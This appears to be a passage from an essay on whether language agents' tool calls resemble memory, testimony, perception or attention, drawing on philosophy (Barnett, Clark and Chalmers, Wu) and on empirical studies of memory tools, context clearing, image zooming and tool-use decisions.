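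Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that combines a stronger model with ordinary code. The code checks whether the figures in an answer appear in any tool result, and recalculates totals from the rows the agent received. False answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. But recalculating from the same rows would give $32,000 again, so this check alone can't detect missing data.

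Agents can also conclude more from a correct result than the tool checked. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash called a tool for verifying evidence and concluded that the timestamps were "in full alignment". The tool did not check whether the places involved were plausible, and the agent missed that problem.

The agent in the office could guard against several of these faults if its script printed the number of readings and the lowest reading as well as the average. A count of 504 would show that half the week was missing, and a minimum of −999 would show that the average included entries that were not temperatures.

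## A note the agent wrote earlier

When an agent opens a note it wrote earlier, it gets back information it once had. This isn't true of a sensor reading, a web page or the output of a new script, so if any tool result counts as a memory, the note should.

Suppose somebody asks the office agent on Monday why the server room gets hot at night. The agent reads a week of temperature logs, finds that the room starts warming shortly after 22:00 every evening, checks the ventilation timetable and works out the cause. It saves one line to a file: "Server room gets hot at night because ventilation stops at 22:00." Then the session ends, and the harness discards the context. On Thursday somebody asks whether the weekly backup, which makes the servers work hard, could start at 23:00. The agent opens the file in a new session and recommends the afternoon instead.

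### How the note comes back

Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude write files outside its context and consult them later. Anthropic recommends it for knowledge that must last across sessions. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context editing*, Claude also gets an automatic warning when its context approaches a set limit, so it can save what matters before old material disappears. In the guide's example, Claude makes many changes to a set of files and writes a summary of the finished changes to memory.

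Developers switch on the memory tool in the same list as the web search tool, and the agent calls both in the same way. The line about ventilation therefore arrives as a tool result, just as a web page would. Only the call shows that the text came from the agent's folder, and it doesn't show who wrote the text. If a technician with access to the folder added a line, the agent would receive her line and its own in the same result.

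Compaction is another way of keeping notes. When a conversation gets too long, the harness asks the model for a summary and replaces the whole history with it. In Anthropic's example, a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to 2,000 or 3,000. The summary then appears under the role "assistant", which marks the model's own words, whereas a tool result appears inside a message with the role "user". So if an agent wrote the same sentence about ventilation in a summary and in a note it later read with a tool, the sentence would come back once as its own words and once as tool output.

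### Barnett on memory and diaries

Barnett argues that reading one's own old note is receiving testimony from one's former self, whereas remembering is not. He acknowledges that most philosophers who have compared memory with testimony treat the two as alike.

Barnett begins with a hearer who cannot tell whether Sherlock or Clouseau is the better detective. If only her belief in Sherlock's claim were justified, she ought to believe Sherlock and suspend judgment about Clouseau, although she has no reason to treat them differently. He considers this flagrantly irrational.

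Memory is different. A woman might reach one conclusion on Monday for good reasons and another on Tuesday for bad ones. On Wednesday she remembers both conclusions and hasn't forgotten her reasons, although she isn't thinking about them. Barnett accepts that her first belief is justified and her second is not. The woman can sensibly give up the second and keep the first, because she can still examine her bad reasons.

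Now suppose that she wrote both conclusions and her reasons in a diary, and over the years forgot all of it. She finds the diary and reads the conclusions but not the reasons. She is now no better placed than the person who listened to Sherlock and Clouseau. One might object that her belief in the bad entry is unjustified because the mistake is her own fault, unlike a stranger's. Barnett replies that this doesn't help her tell which entry is the bad one.

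He explains the difference by the principle that reasons justify a belief only if they are the reasons for which the person holds it. The detective's reasons are still the clues even while he is thinking about lunch, since it would be strange if they changed every time his attention moved. But if he forgets the case entirely and years later reads in his diary that it was Plum, he forms a new belief, and his reason for it is the diary entry.

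The argument depends on Barnett's assumption that calling a belief justified is recommending it. Reliabilists, who reject his verdict on Sherlock and Clouseau, can deny that assumption, and the rest of the argument is then much weaker.

### What the agent gets back

The agent fits the diary case better than most people do. Someone who rereads last week's diary usually remembers some of the week, but the agent starts Thursday's session remembering nothing from Monday's.

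Suppose the file also contains the line "Fan in rack 4 is failing", which the agent wrote on Tuesday after misreading a log. The agent had good support for its conclusion about the ventilation but none for its conclusion about the fan. On Thursday, the two lines look equally trustworthy to it. If Barnett is right, the agent is justified in believing both or neither, based on how reliable its notes generally are. If the source's own reasons can justify a reader's belief, as the transmissivist holds, the agent is justified in believing the line about the ventilation but not the one about the fan. But the agent still can't tell which line is justified, so the transmissivist's verdict doesn't help it decide whether to order a new fan.

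The agent can do better if it also writes down its reasons. The first line could have read "Ventilation stops at 22:00 according to the building timetable; room warmed from about 22:10 on all seven nights." This would give the agent something like the detective's clues, and it could notice, for example, that the timetable was last year's. It would still rely on its earlier self for the claim that the logs showed this pattern, much as a police chief relies on the detective for the contents of a case file.

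Stored reasons don't help justify an agent's belief until the agent reads them. Barnett points out that clues on unread pages of a diary do nothing to justify the reader's belief, because the reader doesn't have them yet. The same goes for a note that ends "see log analysis" if the agent never opens the analysis. Compaction avoids this problem when the summary itself includes the reasons. In its default request for a summary, Anthropic asks the model for the decisions it has made "and their rationale", and for the approaches that didn't work and why. Anthropic also tells the model that the reader may be "another instance of yourself", which is close to Barnett's view of a diary.

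Within a single session, the agent's position is more like ordinary memory. On Monday afternoon, the logs, the timetable and the agent's reasoning are all still in its context, so it has its reasons along with its conclusion. One could object that the model rereads its context at every step, and so is always reading a diary. Some philosophers hold a similar view of people. John Pollock thought a person's current reasons include only what she is currently thinking, and people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Someone who recalls the conclusion of a long argument would then believe it only because she seems to remember it. Barnett objects that, on this view, all the beliefs she isn't thinking about are beliefs only in a loose sense. The agent doesn't face Pollock's difficulty, because what it rereads on Monday afternoon includes the logs and the timetable.

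### Does Otto perceive his notebook?

Barnett allows that a notebook could work as memory if it were really part of its owner's mind. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argued that some notebooks are. Its example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything useful in a notebook that he always carries. When Otto wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, finds that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Inga, who wants to see the same exhibition, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it.

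Clark and Chalmers considered the objection that Otto has to perceive the address and Inga doesn't, and answered that it begs the question. If Otto and his notebook form a single cognitive system, the flow of information between them is "not perceptual at all", because nothing outside the system is acting on it. They conceded that Otto has a visual experience when he looks up the address, but doubted that this matters. Their example was the robot in the *Terminator* films, whose memories are still memories even though he sees them displayed in his field of view.

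In his later *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers calls the claim about perception "something of a stretch". Whether or not Otto's mind extends into the notebook, he plainly sees it. Chalmers now builds perception into the theory, and thinks the interesting cases are those in which part of a person's mind lies outside her body and she interacts with it by perceiving and acting. He contrasts Otto with Diva, an imaginary patient who has lost the ability to do division through brain damage. Doctors restore it by connecting an external silicon circuit directly to her brain. Diva doesn't perceive the circuit, and even philosophers who reject the extended mind are willing to count it as part of her thinking.

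Clark defends the original claim in *Memento's Revenge*. The philosopher Kim Sterelny had objected that notebooks lie in a public space, where others can tamper with them, so people have learned to check what they perceive in a way that they don't check signals inside their own bodies. Clark replies that people often don't check what they perceive either. He suggests that the less a person guards against deception when using a channel, the more that channel resembles an internal one. By this test, if someone began altering Otto's notebook and Otto grew suspicious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind.

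Clark's test gives a strange result for language agents. In the experiments with altered search results, many agents accepted a plausible false answer from the web more often than not, so by this test the web would be close to an internal channel for them. Clark doesn't count the web as internal for people with Google on their phones, because they don't automatically endorse what they find. An agent's failure to check a source is a poor reason for calling the source part of its mind.

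Clark and Chalmers listed a condition, which they were unsure about, that better distinguishes the note from a web page. The person must have endorsed the information in the past, and it must be there because she did. The line about ventilation meets this condition and the technician's line doesn't. The agent can't tell this from the text, so a harness would have to record who wrote each line to preserve the distinction.

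Otto's case also seems less puzzling if we separate the page from what is written on it. He perceives ink marks, but he doesn't perceive where the museum is, just as someone reading a newspaper doesn't perceive the events it reports. The agent likewise receives the words of its note through the same input as everything else. Even if we call this perception, it doesn't follow that the agent perceives the ventilation stopping. Its belief about that depends on the note, and therefore on whether its earlier self got things right.

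### Before and after the agent opens the file

Clark and Chalmers never claimed that Otto's conscious experience extends into his notebook, and Chalmers has since tried to explain why it wouldn't. He holds that consciousness correlates with information that is directly available for global control, which means it can guide reasoning and action without an intermediate step of perception. The address in Otto's notebook has to pass from the page to his eye, then to his visual cortex, then to the parts of his brain that control what he does. The brain states that correspond to his conscious experience need to cover only part of the last stage. A standing belief, such as Inga's belief about the museum before she thinks of it, needs only two-step availability: it can become conscious and then guide action. Chalmers thinks perception may supply the first step for a belief, but consciousness requires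 one-step availability.

He used to give a different explanation, that consciousness needs very high-bandwidth access to information. Vold (2015) criticised this in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, pointing out that computers already process some information faster than brains do, and that vision brings in a great deal of information from outside in roughly real time. She also asked why conscious states should need high bandwidth when unconscious processes, such as those that control a skilled driver's movements, have to be fast too.

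Vold also rejected the idea that direct access is what confines consciousness to the brain, since an added device can be as direct as an eye. Her eyes' access to the scene in front of her, she argued, is no more direct than the access she has through her glasses. She then imagined the "iCog", a device worn on the ear that replaces damaged neurons and connects to the rest of the brain by a wire, and argued that consciousness could extend into it.

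Chalmers accepted the criticism of bandwidth but still relied on directness. He replied that eyes and glasses both get information from the environment, and that the contrast that matters is with information already in the brain, which doesn't have to be perceived. The iCog is not a counterexample, because it is connected like Diva's circuit and its owner doesn't perceive it. He doesn't regard this argument as conclusive, since someone who believes in extended consciousness can deny that consciousness requires direct availability.

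Access consciousness also concerns availability for control, so the distinction applies to agents too. While the note is still in the file, the agent needs at least two steps to use it. Once the agent has opened the file, it needs no further call, and the line is directly available if the context counts as part of the agent. If the context is more like a page held up to the model, only the model's internal representation of the line could be directly available.

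So the dispute over Otto makes little difference to access. Even if the unopened file is part of the agent's memory, the agent is in Inga's position before she thinks of the museum, when her belief isn't guiding anything either. The dispute does affect whether the agent already believes on Thursday morning that the ventilation stops at 22:00.

Some critics say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is when he looks. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". He replies that nobody describes Inga as believing that the address is in her memory, and that Otto uses his notebook just as automatically. The two-step description is often literally true of an agent. In OpenAI's example of a tool call, the model writes that it needs the tool before calling it. An agent that writes "I should check my notes" has a premise in its context about its notes, but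 none yet about ventilation. The description no longer fits if the harness inserts the file at the start of every session, as *Springdrift* does with its summary of recent work, because the agent then doesn't have to decide to look.

### Dropping a result and calling again

Agents also lose information that they could have kept, because tool results take up a lot of space and harnesses often delete old ones to save money. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) studied SWE-agent, a harness in which a language model repairs software by reading files and running tests. In a preliminary experiment, tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn.

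They then compared three ways of running the agent on a benchmark of 500 software problems. The first kept the whole history. The second, called observation masking, kept all the model's reasoning and tool calls but replaced every tool result older than the last ten turns with a placeholder such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." The third had a model summarise older turns and kept only the last ten in full.

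| Model | Solved, full history | Solved, old results masked | Solved, older turns summarised | Cost, full history | Cost, masked | Cost, summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
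| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

Costs are averages per problem. Masking cut them by more than half in four of the five set-ups. The only statistically significant changes in the share of problems solved were in the last row, where masking lowered it by four percentage points and summarising by nine. So apart from that case, discarding most old tool results did no measurable harm. These are 2025 models working on one kind of task, and newer models may cope better with either a long history or a shortened one.

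Anthropic now offers a similar method for all its supported models. By default, clearing starts when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. It removes the oldest tool results first, keeps the three most recent, and leaves a placeholder so that Claude knows something was removed. The calls themselves stay visible. Clearing invalidates the stored version of the prompt that makes repeated processing cheaper, so Anthropic advises developers to clear a lot at once. Anthropic reported that in its own tests on search tasks, clearing improved performance by 29%, and by 39% when combined with the memory tool. In a separate test with 100 turns of web searching, clearing cut token use by 84%.

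Masking puts the agent in a position that Barnett's ordinary cases of memory don't cover. On Monday afternoon, the agent's own sentence "the logs show the room warming from ten" would still be in its context, but the logs would be gone. The agent would be like a detective who remembers that it was Plum but has forgotten the clues. Barnett sets such cases aside as hard ones, and thinks that comparing memory to a diary may be partly right about them. A summary by another model is easier to classify, because the agent depends on that model's account of what happened.

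The agent's old calls are still visible, so it can repeat them. This is more like looking again than remembering, since the second call returns whatever the source contains now. The ventilation timetable will probably be the same, the log file will be longer, and the thermometer will give the current temperature. Anthropic recommends clearing for "large, re-fetchable tool results" such as file contents. A temperature reading from three in the morning can't be fetched again unless something else recorded it.

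People seem to rely on looking again too. The psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan described the world as "an outside memory" in a 1992 paper, and Clark uses the idea to explain experiments on change blindness. In these experiments, viewers often fail to notice when large parts of a filmed scene change while they are attending to something else. Clark thinks the brain treats the scene as a stable substitute for a stored record, since changes of this sort are rare and looking again is easy.

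An agent can make the same mistake. If the building manager changes the ventilation hours on Wednesday, an agent that relies on Monday's conclusion without reopening the timetable will miss the change. Unlike the people watching the film, it can see from the placeholder that something is missing. But a person can usually look back at a scene in a fraction of a second, while each repeated call puts the whole result back into the context that the harness was trying to shorten.

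## Choosing when and where to look: tool calls and attention

An agent that has lost an old tool result has to decide whether to fetch it again, and it makes a similar decision before every call. People make similar choices when they look around, because they can see only a little fine detail at a time and must turn their eyes towards whatever they need to see better. Psychologists call moving the sense organs towards something overt attention. Covert attention means favouring part of what the senses have already taken in, as when a driver keeps her eyes on the road but attends to a cyclist at the edge of her view. Choosing a tool call resembles overt attention, most closely when a model zooms in on a photograph.

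### Zooming into a photograph

Suppose somebody sends the office agent a photo of the server room and asks whether the warning light on rack 4 is on. The photo has 45 megapixels, and the light is about 50 pixels wide. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that models limit the size of the images they take in and shrink larger ones to fit. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts at most 3.8 megapixels, so the light ends up about 15 pixels wide. The agent can find rack 4 in the shrunken photo but may not be able to tell whether the light is on.

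With a zoom tool, the model can write a call with the tool's name and four numbers for the edges of a box, such as [50, 100, 200, 300] in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The tool crops that region from the full-size photo, the harness adds the crop to the context as a new image, and the model either answers or zooms again. In a run logged in *OpenVLHarness* (2026), an agent looking for a can among bottles zoomed in on the bottles at the right, then moved the box by a few units and narrowed its margin to get the can.

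Earlier systems divided the work differently. In V*, which Penghao Wu and Saining Xie published in 2023, a language model listed the objects it couldn't make out, and a separate search procedure went through the image region by region. Wu and Xie also collected a set of questions about small details in large photos, which developers still use as a test. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini, since retired from ChatGPT, which could crop, zoom and rotate images while reasoning. OpenAI reported that its approach answered 95.7% of the V* questions correctly. It also reported that the models sometimes made redundant calls, and sometimes misread an image even when their calls were helpful.

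Lin and colleagues built a harder test. They edited one small object in each of several hundred photos to make three versions with different answers. In one street photo, a woman holds up a smartphone, a calculator or a television remote. A model passes a set only if it answers correctly for all three versions, so it can't pass by guessing that people who hold up small devices are taking pictures. The models received every image at one megapixel. Qwen3.8-27B passed 3.7% of the 762 sets without a zoom tool and 33.3% with one. Claude Haiku 5.5 with the zoom tool and its highest thinking level passed 59.6%, and a model that Lin and colleagues had trained for such questions passed 68.4%. So zooming gives models information they couldn't otherwise get, though all of them still failed many sets.

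### The zoom and the eye

The human eye sees sharply only in a small central area, and people move their eyes about three times a second to bring new things into it. The blurred surroundings help determine where the eyes go next, much as the shrunken photo helps a model place its box. Where people look also depends on what they want to know. In the 1960s the psychologist Alfred Yarbus recorded people's eye movements while they looked at a painting of a family, and found that they looked at different parts when he asked about the family's wealth than when he asked about their ages. An agent's choice of box likewise depends on the user's question, and neither the person nor the agent chooses what is there to be seen.

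However, the photo doesn't change. If the light on rack 4 came on after the photo, zooming in won't reveal it, so the agent is like a person studying a print rather than looking around the room. A camera that the agent could point would remove this difference.

The agent also keeps its earlier views. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes a system that keeps the original image and all earlier crops available, and the model can crop any of them again. When a person's eyes move on, she loses the sharp view of the previous spot, except for what she remembers.

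A third difference is that the crop arrives as a message. The harness in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) returns it in a new user turn, followed by the words "Please examine it," as if a colleague had handed over an enlargement the agent had asked for. The procedure is also slow and uses many tokens. In the test by Lin and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 at its highest thinking level used about 71,000 tokens to answer one question about three versions of a photo, even at one megapixel.

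Models may not start zooming on their own either. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) concludes that developers have to show a model complete worked examples of zooming or give it an extra reward for using the tool. Babies, by contrast, move their eyes from birth, although they take months to control them well.

None of this rules out the analogy, because looking can be slow and clumsy. But since looking is slower and clumsier for an agent than for a person, the agent needs to be more selective about when to do it. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully* instructs the model to zoom only if a detail is too small or unclear in the original image.

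### What a call is worth

The theory of active sensing gives a more exact answer to when a look is worthwhile. The idea goes back at least to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed in 1956 that we measure an experiment by how much we expect it to reduce our uncertainty. We can measure uncertainty about a question by its entropy. If $Y$ is the unknown answer and $p(y)$ is the agent's probability for each possible answer, the entropy in bits is

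$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A yes/no question at even odds has an entropy of one bit, and a question whose answer the agent is certain of has an entropy of zero. The expected information gain of a call $a$ is the entropy of the agent's present belief minus its expected entropy after the result $r$:

$$IG(a) = H(Y) - \sum_r p(r \mid a)\,H(Y \mid r, a)$$

Suppose the agent can zoom in on the warning light, and the reading it gets is right 90% of the time, whether the light is on or off. If the agent starts at even odds, either reading will make it 90% sure. The entropy of its belief falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the call gains 0.53 bits.

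Now suppose that the agent is already 95% sure that the light is off, because warning lights usually are. Its entropy is only 0.29 bits. There is an 86% chance that the reading will be "off", which would make the agent 99.4% sure and leave 0.05 bits. There is a 14% chance that the reading will be "on", in which case the agent should still be 68% sure that the light is off, and its entropy would rise to 0.91 bits. The expected entropy after the call is 0.86 × 0.05 + 0.14 × 0.91, or about 0.17 bits, so the call gains about 0.12 bits.

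The agent can use the same formula to decide where to look, by comparing the gain from each possible box and choosing the box with the largest gain. A box around the door of the server room will gain nothing. The formula also helps the agent decide whether to check something before it knows whether checking is worthwhile, because the agent only needs to know how likely each result is and what that result would show.

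A call's usefulness depends on what the agent has to decide, as well as on how much information it gains. In the second case the agent would consider "off" more likely whatever the zoom showed, so the call makes no difference if the agent only has to give the likelier answer. But if missing a warning would be much worse than a wasted trip to the server room, a 32% chance that the light is on may be enough to send a technician. The call is then worth making even though it gains few bits.

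The formula also takes the agent's probabilities as given. If a model is far too confident that the woman in the street photo is holding a phone, its expected gain from zooming will be small. Lin and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't correct this, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as reading the detail. Their sets of edited photos remove the advantage of guessing. If the three versions are equally common, the rest of the photo leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty about which device it is, and only looking at the device can reduce it.

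### Toolformer's rule and the threshold rule

Toolformer, which Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta published in 2023, used a similar idea to teach a model when to call tools. The model inserted possible calls into ordinary text, and a program ran them. In "400 of the 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed", for example, a calculator call just before "29%" would return 0.29. Schick and colleagues kept a call only if

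$$L^- - L^+ \ge \tau$$

Here $L^+$ is the model's loss on the text that follows when it has both the call and the result. The loss measures how badly the model predicts that text. $L^-$ is the smaller of its losses with no call and with a call but no result, and $\tau$ is a threshold. They then trained the model on the texts with the calls they kept.

This rule measures how much a result helped to predict a text that somebody had already written, whereas expected information gain is a forecast. If the model's probabilities were accurate, and we ignore the extra weight that Toolformer put on the nearest words, the average drop in loss over all possible results and continuations would equal the expected information gain. But the text might be false. If it gave a wrong percentage, the rule would favour a call that returned the same wrong percentage.

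Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Agents as Tool-Use Decision-Makers*, argue that an agent should call an external tool only when the call is "epistemically necessary", meaning that reasoning alone can't supply what the task still requires. The paper's January 2026 version illustrates this with a simple rule in which the agent estimates the probability that it can solve the task internally, then reasons if the estimate is at or above a threshold and calls a tool if it is below. An agent that overestimates this probability will make things up, and one that underestimates it will make needless calls. Wang and colleagues also think needless calls do lasting harm, because an agent that uses tools for problems it could have solved itself doesn't develop its own abilities.

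The threshold rule ignores the quality of the tool. Under it, an agent that doesn't know the server room's temperature would call the thermometer even if it knew the thermometer had jammed, although the expected information gain would be zero. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of work on uncertainty in language models, notes a similar gap in most current methods, which decide whether to call a tool but not how to handle errors in what it returns. The rule's "only" also seems too strict. If the agent is fairly sure from the photo that the warning light is off, one quick zoom may still be sensible when a mistake could ruin the servers.

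### Needless calls and missing calls

If agents followed anything like these rules, they would call tools more often when they were less likely to be right without them. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested this on school arithmetic problems. They had each model try every problem eight times without tools, and called a problem simple for that model if the model succeeded at least half the time. They then gave the model optional tools.

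| Model | Calls per simple problem | Calls per hard problem | Accuracy on simple problems, without → with tools | Accuracy on hard problems, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99.3% → 95.0% | 11.2% → 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.88 | 98.0% → 86.5% | 11.9% → 62.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 71.0% → 72.8% | 23.4% → 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 99.3% → 94.2% | 9.0% → 20.1% |

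Gemini 3 Pro called a tool about equally often on both kinds of problem, and Claude Haiku 4.5 called one more often on the simple ones. The average, including smaller open models, was 0.93 calls per simple problem. Some of the changes in accuracy are probably due to chance, because Zeng and colleagues sorted the problems by the same scores they later used for comparison, and lucky or unlucky scores tend to move back towards the average on a second test. This effect doesn't apply to the call rates.

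Zeng and colleagues also ran some models 1,024 times on each problem without tools and calculated the entropy of their answers. Tools helped most where the answers varied a lot, as active sensing theory predicts. But the number of calls was not consistently related to how often the model was right without tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it nearly always solved, and both it and Gemini 3 often made no call on problems they nearly always got wrong. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, and because its entropy is then low, the formula gives no reason to make a call either. When none of the available tools were relevant to the question, leading models still called one about 20% of the time.

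Some models are better at deciding when to search the web. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 questions on widely known facts and 200 from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believed were published after the models' training ended. One of the news questions was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 others. Mistral Small searched too little. It did not search on 152 of 191 news questions, and on 90 of these it chose the option "not enough information". When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39.

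Part of this selectiveness comes from the questions' wording. About 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", but only one of the other questions did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored models from −1 to 1, rewarding them for searching and then answering correctly and penalizing them for failing to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83–0.85 on the news questions with such a cue and 0.57–0.58 on those without. Apparently a word like "latest" can prompt a search the way a pointing finger can prompt someone to look. The researchers ran each question only once and didn't check their method for detecting searches against the raw records.

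Models may have better information about when they need a tool than their calls suggest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, gave six open models tasks ranging from naming the capital of France to multiplying numbers in the trillions. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easiest tasks. Telling models to use tools sparingly also stopped many calls they needed. Sun and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state just before it began to write. Given one task the model could solve unaided and one it couldn't, the classifier would tell which was which 89–96% of the time, depending on the model.

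Sun and colleagues conclude that the models know when they need tools but don't act on it. More cautiously, the internal state contains information about how hard the task is, which a classifier can extract whether or not the model uses it. For a sum, that information might be just the length of the numbers. Still, it affected what the models did once it was put into words in the context. When Sun and colleagues used the classifier to start each response with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question", the models made 38% fewer calls and lost only 1.7% in accuracy.

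### Looking without taking in

An agent can point its tool at the right place and still misreport the result. In one of the tests by Lin and colleagues, a model called DeepEyes zoomed in on the whole television remote in a woman's hand and then wrote that "the zoomed-in image confirms that the person is holding a smartphone." Given the same crop in a new conversation, it answered "TV remote". So the model could identify the remote from the crop, but its original answer seems to have come from what the woman's pose usually means.

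People can also look straight at something and fail to notice it. Viewers counting passes in a film of a ball game often miss a person in a gorilla suit, and eye-tracking shows that some of them looked directly at the gorilla. This is one reason psychologists separate overt from covert attention, and an account of attention in agents needs a similar distinction.

The philosopher Wayne Wu gives an account of attention in *Attention as Selection for Action* (2011) and later books. He starts from what he calls the Many-Many Problem. At any moment a person could respond to many things in many ways, and to act she has to connect one of those things to one of those responses. For Wu, attending to something is selecting it to guide what one does, including mental actions such as working something out. A person reaching for a mug attends to the mug because its position and shape guide her hand, even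 though the spoon next to it is just as visible.

On Wu's account, a tool call is an action that attention guides, not attention itself. When the office agent writes the four numbers for its box, the part of the shrunken photo showing rack 4 has to guide those numbers, and Wu would call that selection attending. After the crop arrives, the agent has to select again, so that its answer is guided by the state of the light and not by the label beside it or by general knowledge of warning lights. DeepEyes selected well enough to place the box on the remote, but the remote did not guide its answer, so on Wu's account it wasn't attending to the remote when it answered.

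Other experiments have found both kinds of failure. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with a zoom tool. They then examined 370 cases in which one of them, Qwen2.5-VL, answered wrongly both before and after training, with and without the tool. In 271 of these cases, the model never called the tool. The researchers checked 100 of those and judged that it should have used the tool in 82. In the other 99 cases, the model did zoom, but the crop was in the wrong place in 52. In 37, the crop showed what the model needed and it still answered wrongly, and in 10 the detail was hard to make out even after zooming.

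Training can improve the second selection alone. Lin and colleagues trained two models on sets of edited photos. The smaller one zoomed in on the right object about as often as a model trained on each photo separately, but it read the object correctly more often.

Some tool calls give the agent nothing new to select from. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu et al., 2026) describes an agent that was asked what a glove in a photo was made of. It ran code that reloaded the photo without cropping or enlarging it, and then answered. Guo and colleagues studied two such agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, and found that 93.2% and 96.0% of the problems they solved with tools could also be solved without them, either by the same agent or by a similar model trained without tools. When DeepEyesV2 called a tool, its answer changed from wrong to right 9.3% of the time and from right to wrong 9.4% of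 the time, compared with its answers when it couldn't call tools.

Guo and colleagues also kept the agents' calls but replaced the results with an empty placeholder. For 90.0% of questions about photographs, this didn't change whether DeepEyesV2 answered correctly. When they instead kept the result and deleted the call, the figure was 82.8%. For Thyme, it was about 99% either way. Toolformer's rule was meant to exclude calls like these by requiring the result to help more than the call alone does. DeepEyesV2 and Thyme are small by current standards, and many of the questions didn't require fine detail, which probably explains why zooming made much more difference in the test by Lin and colleagues.

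One might object that Wu's account makes attention too easy to achieve, since a thermostat also selects one input to guide one output. Because Wu is describing what subjects do when they act, his defenders can answer that a thermostat isn't a subject and has no actions to guide. The same answer would exclude a language agent if it isn't a subject either. Readers who are unsure whether it is one can still use the account to say what an agent's selection would have to do to resemble attention.

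### Querying tools in succession

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, derives a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and argues that a system with more of them is a better candidate for being conscious. Butlin, Long and colleagues defended the method again in a 2025 article. The four indicators from global workspace theory are a set of specialised modules that can work in parallel, a workspace of limited capacity with a bottleneck, the broadcast of its contents to all the modules, and state-dependent attention. With state-dependent attention, what is in the workspace now affects what enters it next, so the system can query its modules in succession to carry out a complex task.

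Language agents' tool calls often fit this description of successive queries. The model in *SenseNova-MARS* (2025) chooses at each turn between searching the web for text, searching for similar images and cropping its current picture, and it receives the whole history of earlier calls and results. The office agent might crop the photo, read the code "E4" beside the light, search the manufacturer's site for its meaning, learn that it signals overheating and then call the thermometer. It couldn't have written the search query before reading the code, so what it had already found determined where it looked next.

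But state-dependent attention is only one of the four indicators, and an agent's tools don't supply the others. A workspace would broadcast its contents to every module, but the thermometer tool receives only the name of a room from the context. The context also has no obvious bottleneck, and any competition for entry to a workspace would have to happen inside the model. So even an agent that chose its calls perfectly would satisfy at most one indicator, and defenders of a workspace in language agents need to look elsewhere for the other three.

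The evidence on needless calls weakens the case for this one too. An agent that reads "E4" and searches for it is responding to what is in its context. But the models Zeng and colleagues tested called tools at much the same rate whether or not they could solve the problem without them.

### Asking, and being interrupted

Tool calls differ in how much they resemble looking. The box in a zoom call determines which pixels come back, as the direction of gaze determines what falls on the centre of the eye. A web search is more like asking a librarian. The agent has to put its need into words, which looking doesn't require, and the search engine interprets them and selects which pages to return. If the agent searches for "server heat limits", it may get pages about a different kind of server, and rewording the query may help. The thermometer call falls between the two, since it contains a word,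 the name of the room, but the tool doesn't have to interpret it.

Choosing a call does not make its result a perception, since people also choose whom to ask and what to try to remember. When the office agent opens its note about the ventilation instead of reading the logs again, it is choosing between sources, and the note could still be memory or testimony. The attention analogy therefore bears on how information becomes available to the agent, and much less on what sort of information it is.

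The most serious difference is that some things, such as a crash in the next room, get people's attention without their choosing. An agent can't make up for this by calculating expected information gain. If it is 99.9% sure that the server room is cool, it will expect to learn almost nothing from checking the thermometer, and it will go on expecting this while the room heats up.

A harness could add an alert the model didn't request, such as "Server room above 30 °C", in the middle of a task about a printer. But the developer has to decide in advance what deserves an alert. An unexpected loud noise can capture a person's attention, whereas a harness that monitors only the temperature will send nothing when water comes through the ceiling. The harness also has to wait for the model to finish its current step, unless it interrupts the model.

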